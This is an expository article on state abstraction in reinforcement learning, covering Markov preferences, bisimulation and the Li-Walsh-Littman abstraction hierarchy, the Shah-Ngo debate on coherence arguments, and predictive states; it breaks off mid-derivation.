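# Reward-inclusive and reward-free state abstraction, and the circularity of defining Markov preferences

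## States, histories and the claim that preferences are Markov

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can over many steps. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the past affects what happens next only through the present state. Researchers also call an agent's preferences Markov, or state-based, when its ranking of possible futures depends on the present state and not on how that state came about.

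For a driver who wants to get home by the shortest road, the best turning at any junction depends only on the junction. A driver who wants to get home without using any street twice may rank the same two turnings differently on different evenings, depending on the route so far. This second driver's preferences are not Markov if the state is just the position on the map. They become Markov if the modeller redefines the state as the position plus a list of the streets already used, even though the driver's aim is the same. Whether the claim "this agent's preferences are Markov" excludes anything therefore depends on what the modeller meant by "state", and in particular on whether the modeller consulted the agent's preferences while defining it.

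### Decision processes, with and without reward

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state after each action, and a rule for reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its states are two battery levels, high and low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies during a search and it has to be rescued. The current battery level and the action determine the odds of each next battery level and reward, so knowing what happened earlier doesn't improve the prediction.

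Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", so the modeller must include in the state every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future. The future here includes reward, because the textbook writes the dynamics as a joint probability, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, of the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$. A fact about the past that affects later rewards therefore belongs in the state, even if it affects no later observation.

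Other authors define states separately from reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call a Markov decision process without its reward function a "controlled Markov process", and then ask which rewards one could add to it. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise begins with states, actions and transitions and introduces reward separately. Under this convention, the states are specified before the agent's preferences.

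An agent need not see the state at all. What it has is a history, the full sequence of actions and observations up to now:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats the environment as a black box and forms each new history by adding the latest action and observation to the old one. These histories contain no rewards. This matters because if the agent could observe its rewards, predicting observations would also mean predicting rewards, and no definition of state by prediction could leave reward out.

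A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of odds over actions, for each history. A simpler policy looks only at the current state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted return from taking that action now and following some policy afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, this is the optimal Q-value, which satisfies

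$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(h',a')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the next history. In words: the expected reward now, plus the discounted value of the best thing to do next.

### Reward as against utility

Reward is given at each step, whereas utility in decision theory is assigned to whole outcomes, and an outcome can be an entire history. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classical result on when an agent's preferences can be represented by such a utility. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, and its preferences never form a cycle. Suppose also that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers, and that for any lottery ranked between two others, the agent is indifferent between that lottery and some mixture of the other two. Then there is a utility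 function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does.

Utility numbers mean little on their own, since doubling every utility and adding seven gives a function that represents the same preference. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward and value to the syntax of a language and preference to its meaning, because a reward of 7 means nothing until we specify how rewards combine and which preference their total represents.

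Getting from utility to reward is almost too easy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a utility $u$ over finite histories and define the reward for a new step $t$ after history $h$ as the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The sum of these rewards along any history is the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, because the middle terms cancel. (With a discount, dividing the reward after $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$ makes them cancel again.) So any preference that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can be represented as a sum of rewards. However, the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues had to add a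 fifth axiom.

### Markov preferences and their free parameter

A state abstraction is a rule that sorts states or histories into classes and treats each class as one state. The model of the can-collecting robot already uses one, since a real battery has many levels of charge and the modeller has grouped them into two. An abstraction $\phi$ is finer than $\psi$, and $\psi$ is coarser than $\phi$, if $\phi$ never merges histories that $\psi$ keeps apart, that is, if $\phi(h) = \phi(h')$ always implies $\psi(h) = \psi(h')$. Ten bands of charge, five inside "high" and five inside "low", are finer than the two levels. Sorting histories by battery level is neither finer nor coarser than sorting them by time of day, so some abstractions can't be ranked this way. The finest possible abstraction gives every history its own class, and the coarsest puts all histories into one class.

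A preference over policies is Markov relative to an abstraction $\phi$ if some reward function $R(\phi(h), a)$ of the current class and action represents it. A reward function represents a preference if one policy has a higher expected discounted return than another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The definition doesn't fix $\phi$, so we have to specify it before asking whether an agent's preferences are Markov.

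If a preference is Markov relative to a coarse abstraction, it is also Markov relative to every finer one, though not necessarily relative to a coarser one. Each fine class lies inside a single coarse class and can inherit that class's reward. When the state is the full history, the difference reward of Bowling and colleagues is a function of the current state, and every preference over finite histories that meets the four classical conditions is Markov.

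Pitis makes a related but weaker assumption, which he calls "Markov preference". Under this assumption, preferences over prospects, which are pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there, don't depend on the time or on the history before the state. That alone doesn't produce a reward function. Pitis describes a walker on one of three parallel cliff paths who can jump down a level but can't climb back up. He assigns reasonable-looking utilities to the possible walks and shows that no three-state process with a fixed discount can reproduce them. His remedy is to let the discount vary with the state and action. Since a preference can lack a Markov reward for reasons unrelated to memory, it helps to check whether memory is the cause in a given case.

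Conversely, suppose that reward depends only on state and action, and that the state is also good enough to predict the next state. Then any given way of continuing has the same expected return after two histories that end in the same state, so the agent must rank the continuations the same way after both. To refute the claim that preferences are Markov for a particular choice of state, it is enough to find two histories that end in the same state but after which the agent ranks the same continuations differently. If "state" means position, the driver who won't repeat a street provides such a pair at almost any junction.

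Refutations of this general kind are not rare. Abel and colleagues held the states fixed, excluded rewards that depend on history, and proved that in some environments no Markov reward can express certain tasks. They proved this for tasks given as sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies, and orderings of trajectories.

### Shah, Ngo and the domain of utility

The choice between states and histories became disputed in arguments about advanced AI. Coherence arguments start from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards, for instance by paying to swap apples for bananas, bananas for cherries and cherries for apples. Proponents argue that a highly capable agent will have no such visible flaws, so it will look like a maximiser of expected utility. Some readers also concluded that it would pursue goals in the world, which would be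 dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that "it maximises utility" has no content here as long as utility may range over whole histories. The proof takes one line. Pick any policy, and let $U(h,a) = 1$ if that policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step and any departure from it earns less, so the policy maximises utility. This works for a robot that does nothing but twitch. (In a world that can end, the construction needs a small repair, since an agent might give up one point to dodge the ending and collect more points afterwards. Paying 1 only while the entire history so far agrees with the policy fixes that.)

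Shah did not dispute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of its conditions concern lotteries, and when every action has a certain result they reduce to having a ranking without cycles. An observer who sees one history happen can always put that history at the top of the ranking. The theorem is more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world, but restricting them to snapshots is an extra premise that needs a defence. Shah thought defences were available, for example that people will want to build systems that achieve outcomes, but that the mathematics doesn't supply one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, took the opposite side. Another reply is that a training process that grades later outcomes will weed out an agent that goes round in circles, even if some strange utility function over histories would make its behaviour rational.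 That may well be right, but it is a claim about how people make agents, which is the kind of premise Shah said the argument needed.

Richard Ngo then compared preferences over states with preferences over trajectories. He modelled the world as a Markov decision process without rewards, in which a state is a snapshot of the entire universe and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If preferences are over states, the traveller is incoherent, having paid $150 to end up back at the start, but if they are over trajectories, the traveller may just like round trips. No observed sequence of actions could count as incoherent under the trajectory interpretation, and Ngo considered this a decisive reason not to use that interpretation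 to predict behaviour.

Defining preferences over states also has problems. Some ordinary goals don't fit into a snapshot. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and no single year need contain evidence of whether that happened. A musician might want to play a song from start to finish, and would not be content to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. If snapshots are taken literally, preferences over them also rule out too little. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt, so the traveller has not returned to the same state and has not gone in a circle. To fault the traveller's preferences at all, one must first group snapshots by the features that people find important.

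The content of "preferences over states" depends on how finely the states are distinguished. If the states are coarse enough, the claim that preferences are Markov rules out sensible goals, but it weakens as the states become finer, until it rules out nothing. A snapshot that includes everyone's memories and every physical trace is already most of the way to being a history.

### A state that already knows the preference

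So someone has to choose how finely to distinguish states, and the natural choice is to keep the distinctions that matter and discard the rest. Wei Dai, in a reply to this dispute, suggested merging trajectories that no optimisation process is likely to distinguish. Reinforcement learning has its own abstractions, many of which group situations partly by the reward they lead to. An abstraction is reward-inclusive if its definition uses reward, value or the optimal action, and reward-free if its definition uses only actions and observations.

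The claim that preferences are Markov may be circular. Suppose some part of the past matters to the agent. A reward-inclusive definition may put that part in the state, and the agent's preferences then depend on the past only through the state, by definition. Restricting preferences to states was meant to give content to the claim that the agent maximises utility, but in that case the restriction is empty, because the state includes whatever would have violated it.

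Pitis acknowledges this possibility and gives four grounds for assuming that preferences ignore the past. First, one can look only at time zero, where there is no past. Second, the usual ways of scoring policies in a Markov decision process imply the assumption. Third, designers impose it in practice when they build agents that act on the current input alone. Fourth, if all else fails, one can derive from the preferences a new "internal" process for which the assumption holds. This last ground is the suspicious one, and Haskell (2026) recently developed a more elaborate version of it in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. The paper makes it a convention that preferences are always relative to a stated system of states, and then derives from a decision maker's preferences the smallest addition to the physical state that they require.

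Either construction is fine as a planning tool, since a planner needs a state that includes whatever affects the payoff. But if the state is defined using the agent's preferences, those preferences are Markov by construction, so reporting that they are Markov is not a finding about the agent. If the states are defined independently of the preferences, the claim can rule out some preferences, as even a toy coherence theorem shows.

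### The fork and the lamp

We can test the suspicion in a very small world. An agent starts at a fork and goes north or south. Both routes lead to the same hall, where the agent stays forever. The hall has one lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off when the agent arrives, whichever route it took. At each step in the hall, the agent sees the lamp and either presses a switch, which flips the lamp for the next step, or waits, which leaves it unchanged.

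The agent's history includes its route, because it includes the action the agent took at the fork. But nothing the agent can see in the hall, now or later, depends on the route, so no one could learn the route by watching the lamp.

The discount is 0.9, and the fork itself pays nothing. Each step in the hall pays according to the lamp as the agent finds it, before any press takes effect. The environment stays the same throughout, and only the reward varies, among these four:

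| Reward per step in the hall | North, lamp on | North, lamp off | South, lamp on | South, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Route reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the lamp reward, if the lamp is on, the agent should wait forever, which has a Q-value of 10. If it is off, the agent should press, which earns nothing now and 10 from the next step, for a Q-value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Pressing when the lamp is on is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, and waiting one step when it is off is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so each mistake loses 0.9. At the fork, both routes are worth $0.9 \times (10 + 9)/2 = 8.55$.

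Under the route reward, north is worth 9 and south is worth 0, and once the agent is in the hall, nothing it does makes any difference. Under the match reward, both routes are again worth 8.55, but the agent does best with the lamp on if it went north and off if it went south.

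## How reward enters each level of the abstraction hierarchy

In the hall of the lamp example, the agent can be in four situations, depending on whether it came from the north or the south and whether the lamp is on or off. A planner that knows the reward can often merge some of them. The strictest standard method is bisimulation, which groups situations so that, for every action, members of a class have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each class. This definition refers to the classes it is supposed to produce, so it is easiest to understand by following an algorithm that builds them.

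### Splitting blocks until they are stable

In 1997 Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted a method for shrinking finite automata to decision processes. It works on a partition, which divides the states into blocks. They call a block stable if, for every action, all its members have the same probability of moving to any given block. The procedure is short:

1. Put two states in the same starting block exactly when they give the same reward for every action.
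2. Look for a block whose members differ in their probability of moving to some block under some action, and split it into groups whose members agree.
3. Repeat step 2 until every block is stable.

Each split adds a block, so with finitely many states the process must end. It also never splits more than necessary. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a block in some stable partition that refines the starting one, they have equal probabilities of moving to each block of that finer partition. Every starting block is a union of those finer blocks, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ also have equal probabilities of moving to each starting block, and step 2 does not separate them. The same argument applies after every split. The algorithm therefore ends with the coarsest stable partition that refines the starting one, which is unique.

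Dean and Givan's example has three true-or-false facts, A, B and C, which give eight states. The reward is 1 when A is true and 0 otherwise, so the starting partition has two blocks. When A is false, the chance that it becomes true depends on B, so the algorithm splits the "A false" block by the value of B. The resulting three blocks are stable. None of them depends on C, because C affects neither the reward nor anything the reward depends on. A planner can solve a problem with three states instead of eight, giving each block the reward of any of its members, and Dean and Givan proved that an exact solution of the small problem yields an exact solution of the large one. The guarantee still holds if the algorithm splits blocks more than necessary, which is useful because finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard when logical formulas over such facts describe the blocks.

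Reward appears only in step 1, since the later steps use only transition probabilities. Dean and Givan mention that in classical planning one might start by separating goal states from all the others. One could also start from what the agent sees, such as by separating "lamp on" from "lamp off" in the hall, and those two blocks are stable at once, whatever the reward. But the algorithm needs some distinction to start from. If all states begin in a single block, every action keeps every state in that block with probability 1, and the algorithm stops without splitting it. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a "reward free" version of bisimulation, which keeps the current variables that influence each variable in the next state.

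To run the algorithm on the whole lamp world, we need the same actions in every state. The first action means "go north" at the fork and "wait" in the hall, and the second means "go south" at the fork and "press" in the hall. Under the match reward, one starting block contains the two situations that pay 1, which are north with the lamp on and south with the lamp off. The other contains the two hall situations that pay 0 and the fork, which also pays 0. This second block is unstable because the first action leads to a paying situation half of the time from the fork, but never from the two hall situations. The algorithm therefore splits off the fork. After that, waiting keeps every hall situation in its block and pressing moves it to the other hall block, so all the blocks are stable.

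Under the match reward, the hall has two classes, which we can call "match" and "mismatch". Each contains one situation with the lamp on and one with the lamp off, so we can't tell from the class alone what the agent sees. The lamp reward also gives two classes in the hall, lamp on and lamp off, and the route reward gives north and south. In both cases, the fork starts in the unrewarded block and a single split removes it. Under the zero reward, there is one class, which includes the fork. The environment was the same in all four runs, so these differences come from the reward.

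### Five levels, from the full model to the best action

Bisimulation may preserve more than a planner needs. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged existing abstractions into five levels, from finest to coarsest. In the table, $P(c \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to class $c$, and $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$.

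| Level | Condition for putting $s_1$ and $s_2$ in one class | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | $R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)$ and $P(c \mid s_1,a)=P(c \mid s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and class $c$ | Rewards and transitions, one step ahead |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$ that acts alike within each class | The value of every action under every such policy |
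| $Q^*$-irrelevance | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | Some action is optimal in every member of the class, and $V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$ | A best action and its value |
| Policy-irrelevance | Some action is optimal in every member of the class | A best action |

All five levels are reward-inclusive. The top one depends on $R$ itself, and the others depend on reward through values or optimal actions. Model-irrelevance is the same concept as bisimulation. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this equivalence from a more general theory of systems, in which the model-irrelevance abstractions are the maps that send each state to its class in some bisimulation.

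Unlike the original, the second row restricts $\pi$ to policies that act alike within each class, so that model-irrelevance implies $Q^\pi$-irrelevance. Li and colleagues stated this implication for all policies, but Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, showed that it fails for policies that treat two merged states differently. In the hall, for example, the two situations with the lamp on are bisimilar under the lamp reward. Suppose a policy always waits if the agent came from the north and always presses if it came from the south. Waiting once and then following this policy is worth 10 if the agent came from the north. If it came from the south, the same is worth only $1 + 0.9/(1-0.81) \approx 5.74$, because from the next step on the lamp is lit only every other step.

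With that restriction, each level implies the one below it. For the first step, let the classes satisfy model-irrelevance and let $\pi$ act alike within each class. We can compute its Q-values by starting from $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere and repeatedly applying

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{c} P(c \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid c)\, Q_n(c,a').$$

If $Q_n$ is the same for all members of a class, we can sum over classes instead of individual states. Members of a class also share $R(s,a)$ and $P(c \mid s,a)$, so $Q_{n+1}$ is the same for all of them. By induction, this holds for every $n$, and the $Q_n$ converge to $Q^\pi$ because $\gamma < 1$.

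The second row covers $Q^\pi$ only for policies that act the same way in every state of a class, so to get from $Q^\pi$ to $Q^*$ we have to check that some optimal policy does this. We start with any policy that acts the same way within each class and replace it with one that picks, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value under the old policy. States in the same class have identical Q-values, so if we break ties by a fixed rule, they all get the same new action. Repeating this step is policy iteration, which reaches an optimal policy in a finite decision process. That optimal policy, like every policy before it, acts the same way within each class, so the second row already requires $Q^*$ to agree within each class.

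$Q^*$-irrelevance implies $a^*$-irrelevance. If each action has the same $Q^*$ value in every state of a class, then an action that is optimal in one of those states is optimal in all of them, with the same value. Policy-irrelevance is $a^*$-irrelevance without the requirement that the values match, so it follows too.

None of these implications can be reversed. For example, suppose each state has only one action and the discount is 0.9. One state gives a reward of 1 and then ends the episode. Another gives 0 and leads to a third state, which gives 10/9 and then ends the episode. The first two states both have value 1 under every policy, so $Q^\pi$-irrelevance allows them to be merged, but bisimulation does not because their immediate rewards differ.

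In the next example, two corridors each take one step to walk and end in a room with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, while the right door gives 0 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. An optimal agent takes the left door, so both corridors have a value of 0.9 and $Q^*$-irrelevance can merge them. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance can't merge them while the rooms remain separate states, because under a policy that always goes right, the corridors have values of 0 and 0.45. The two rooms have the same best action with the same value, so $a^*$-irrelevance can merge them, but $Q^*$-irrelevance can't because their right doors have different Q-values.

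The route reward separates the last two levels. Once the agent is in the hall, every action is optimal, so policy irrelevance merges all four situations. $a^*$-irrelevance keeps north apart from south because their values are 10 and 0. This is the only one of the four rewards under which the five levels don't all group the hall's situations the same way. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) introduced policy irrelevance and tested it on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger from one of four places and drive to another. Until the taxi has picked up the passenger, the destination doesn't affect where it should drive. The destination does affect how long the trip will take, and every move has a reward of -1, so an abstraction that preserves values generally has to keep it.

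At the bottom two levels there may also be no single coarsest abstraction. Suppose three states have equal value, with only action $a$ optimal in the first, only $b$ in the second, and both in the third. The third state can join either of the others, but the three can't all share a class. Jong and Stone similarly noticed that if the modeller records an important variable twice, either copy is irrelevant given the other, but the modeller can't drop both.

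### Which levels are safe for planning and learning

Coarser levels give smaller problems, and the planner needs to know how far down it is safe to go. To plan with classes, one has to give each class its own rewards and transitions. Where members of a class $c$ differ, the usual approach is to average them with some weights $w(s)$ that add up to 1:

$$\bar R(c,a)=\sum_{s\in c} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad \bar P(c' \mid c,a)=\sum_{s\in c} w(s)\,P(c' \mid s,a).$$

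Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list the results. An optimal policy for the averaged problem is also optimal in the original problem at the first four levels, but at the level of policy-irrelevance it may not be. The reason is that $V^*$ is constant within classes at the first four levels, so we can write it as $V^*(c)$ and calculate

$$\bar R(c,a)+\gamma\sum_{c'}\bar P(c' \mid c,a)\,V^*(c')=\sum_{s\in c} w(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

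The right-hand side is at most $V^*(c)$, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in every member with positive weight. The definition of $a^*$-irrelevance guarantees at least one such action. $V^*$ therefore solves the averaged problem, and if every member has positive weight, an action that is optimal for the class is optimal for each member.

Policy-irrelevance merges states with different values, so a merged class $c$ has no single $V^*(c)$ to put into the calculation. Under the route reward, it turns the hall into one class, and both routes from the fork lead there. A planner working with the classes computes equal values for north and south and may well go south, getting 0 instead of 9.

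Jong and Stone give an example in which policy-irrelevance abstraction makes the agent prefer the wrong action. In each of two starting states, one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where any action gives 3. The other gives 1 and leads to a state where the agent can receive at most 1. Without discounting, the first action is worth 3 and the second is worth 2. But the two later states share an optimal action, so policy-irrelevance merges them. Both starting actions then appear to lead to the same state, and the agent learns to prefer the one with the immediate reward of 1. Jong and Stone propose using such an abstraction only inside an option, an extended action that the agent can choose to start, so that the agent can learn not to use the option where the abstraction does harm.

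The results for learning are similar. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each class and action, and after each step moves it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next class. At the first three levels, these estimates converge to the optimal Q-values. With $a^*$-irrelevance they may never converge, because the value of an inferior action can depend on which state in the class the agent is in, and the mix of states changes as the agent's behaviour changes. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates do converge if the agent's behaviour is fixed, and that choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal in either case. With policy-irrelevance, the action with the highest estimate can be wrong even when the estimates converge. Methods that search directly for a good policy, without estimating values, may still work.

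Walsh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid world in which a state consists of a position, given by X and Y, and two variables, Color and Counter, that each take $d$ values. Besides moving, the agent can advance Color or Counter, but neither action helps it. Advancing Counter always costs 1, whereas advancing Color costs one more than the current color's number. $Q^*$-irrelevance drops Counter but has to keep Color, because Color affects the value of a suboptimal action. This reduces the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. $a^*$-irrelevance keeps only X and Y, so its size doesn't grow with $d$. Policy-irrelevance keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a policy that is suboptimal in the full grid. The coarsest level that guarantees optimal planning is therefore $a^*$-irrelevance.

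In practice, finding out which states have the same optimal action and value generally requires solving the problem first. Walsh and colleagues therefore solve some small problems, note which variables mattered in any of them, and keep only those variables in a larger problem of the same kind. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) relaxes the conditions so that merged states need only be similar. If their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, planning with the merged states loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2, where the largest possible value is 10.

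The bound for an approximate version of model-irrelevance is much weaker because it also grows with the number of states. For the lamp world's five states and the same $\varepsilon$, it is 92, which is too large to guarantee anything. Both bounds go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, consistent with the results for exact abstractions.

### Distances, learned states and fixed agents

Much of the later work replaces the question of whether two states are bisimilar with the question of how far apart they are. The usual distance satisfies

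$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big(|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big)\Big),$$

where $W_d$ is the least average distance, measured by $d$ itself, over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. Reward plays the same part here as in Dean and Givan's algorithm. If all rewards are equal, a distance of zero between all states solves the equation, since the second term can only pass on differences in reward that arise later.

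*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses distances of this kind to decide how fine an abstraction should be as the agent learns. The method starts with coarse classes. The error in the agent's value estimates is at most the sum of two terms, one from incomplete learning and one from the abstraction. Once the learning term has fallen to the size of the abstraction term, further practice with the same classes gains little, so the method refines them.

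Deep reinforcement learning systems usually learn a representation of the state and have to approximate these conditions from samples. A common approach trains the representation to predict the next reward and its own next value, the two halves of model-irrelevance. Other approaches train it to reproduce a bisimulation distance, because bisimulation ignores anything irrelevant to reward, such as a video playing in the background of a robot's camera image. Luo and colleagues tested five methods that learn distances, together with baselines, on 370 task configurations with various kinds of noise. When they isolated the effect of learning a distance, they found that it contributed little to filtering out noise. Much of the success of the best method on tasks without images came from predicting its own next state and normalising its features.

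*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies the same two requirements to whole histories, for agents that can't see the state. One part of its training objective is largest when the learned state has all the information needed to predict the current reward. The other is largest when the learned state predicts the next learned state as well as the full history would.

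Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, allow coarser classes by weighting mismatches in reward and transition by how often a policy visits each history. A large mismatch therefore matters little if the agent rarely gets there. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. Eight classes of history, each standing for a direction of movement, are enough to find the goal in near-optimal time. With a discount, histories that leave the agent three steps and thirty steps from the goal have different values, so $Q^*$-irrelevance would put them in separate classes. With few enough classes, training near the goal can prepare the agent for starting much farther away.

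Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, go further and define state by the performance of one particular agent. Agents built on language models usually reread their entire history before each action. Chittepu and colleagues leave the agent as it is and replace the history with a shorter state, which a small program updates at each step:

$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

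The full history would trivially be good enough, so the method searches for a program that greatly reduces the text the agent has to read while keeping its success rate within a set fraction of its rate with the full history. A language model proposes changes to candidate programs, and a genetic algorithm keeps the better ones. Over ten families of tasks in two text-based environments, the resulting states cut the agent's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, but the difference was not statistically detectable (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

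The paper has a small hierarchy of its own, made up of three possible requirements, from strongest to weakest. One could require that the agent choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as before, that it succeed about as often, or only that it not succeed much less often. The first implies the second because if the action probabilities differ by a total of at most $\delta$ over an episode, the chance of success can change by at most $\delta$. The second implies the third because a limit on changes in either direction also limits decreases. Chittepu and colleagues use the weakest requirement, which allows states that make the agent better.

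This is still a reward-inclusive abstraction, with task success as the reward, but it is quite different from the five levels. The condition applies to a whole program, so it doesn't test whether two given histories are equivalent. It also depends on which model uses the state. A weaker language model might need a note of something that a stronger one could infer, even if both have the same task and measure of success.

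An abstraction can depend on the agent without depending on reward. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) groups together histories that agents with limited memory and a limited horizon cannot tell apart. It compares histories only by the observations that may follow, not by success at a task.

### The state underneath the hierarchy

The five levels of Li and colleagues simplify a decision process that is already specified, including a reward function $R(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. Each level makes the state coarser while preserving something that this reward determines. Ni and colleagues extended the hierarchy from states to histories, where it is easy to ensure that the reward depends only on the current history and action, because a history leaves nothing out.

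*Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) concerns a robot that decides where to move its hand by narrowing its attention in several stages. The paper first adds the current stage and point of focus to the underlying state, because otherwise the underlying process would not be Markov. It then shows that the compressed state satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance, the condition it relies on for Q-learning to converge.

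In the lamp world, the corresponding step was to describe each situation in the hall by both the lamp and the route. Under the match reward, the reward in "lamp on" depends on the route, so if the modeller had used the lamp alone, no function $R(s,a)$ of the lamp and the action would have given the right rewards. Dean and Givan's algorithm could not then have formed its initial blocks. It arrived at "match" and "mismatch" only because the state already included the route.

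## State defined by predicting observations alone

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts from states a modeller has supplied. One can instead build states from the agent's histories, without using reward, by merging two histories whenever they imply the same probabilities for everything the agent might observe later.

### Merging histories with the same future

A test is a finite sequence of future actions and observations, such as "wait, see the lamp on, press, see it off". The prediction $p(t \mid h)$ for a test $t$ after a history $h$ is the probability that the agent would see those observations, in that order, if it took those actions. Two histories are predictively equivalent if all their predictions agree:

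$$h \sim h' \iff p(t \mid h) = p(t \mid h') \text{ for every test } t.$$

The classes of this relation are the predictive states. The definition fixes the actions in advance, but equivalent histories also give the same predictions for an agent that reacts to what it observes, provided it follows the same policy after both. Under a policy, the probability of a sequence of actions and observations is $p(t \mid h)$ multiplied by the policy's probability of choosing each action along the way, and these factors are the same after either history.

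For the classes to work as states, they must be closed under extension, meaning that members of a class stay together after the same further action and observation. To prove this, suppose $h \sim h'$, and write $hao$ for the history $h$ followed by action $a$ and observation $o$. If $t$ is a test, then so is $aot$, and

$$p(aot \mid h) = p(ao \mid h)\; p(t \mid hao).$$

If $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, then $p(aot \mid h) = p(aot \mid h')$ and $p(ao \mid h) = p(ao \mid h')$. When $p(ao \mid h)$ is positive, dividing the first equation by the second gives $p(t \mid hao) = p(t \mid h'ao)$ for every $t$. When it is zero, $o$ is impossible after action $a$ in both cases, so neither $hao$ nor $h'ao$ can occur. We classify only histories that can occur, so these two need no class.

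An agent can work out its next class from its current class, its action and its next observation, without the rest of its history. The class and action also determine the probability of each next observation, and so of each next class. Predictive states therefore form a Markov decision process without a reward function.

The predictive states are the coarsest grouping of histories that is sufficient for prediction. A grouping is sufficient if any two histories in the same class have the same prediction for every test. Such histories are predictively equivalent by definition, so they also share a predictive state. Every sufficient grouping is therefore at least as fine as the predictive states, which are themselves sufficient. The coarsest grouping is unique because two coarsest groupings would each have to be at least as fine as the other, which would make them identical.

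That proof is short because sufficiency asks for so much. It is often easier to check only the next observation. Suppose a grouping is closed under extension, and each class fixes the probability of the next observation for every action. We can then multiply one step at a time,

$$p(a_1o_1a_2o_2\cdots \mid h) = p(a_1o_1 \mid h)\; p(a_2o_2 \mid ha_1o_1)\cdots,$$

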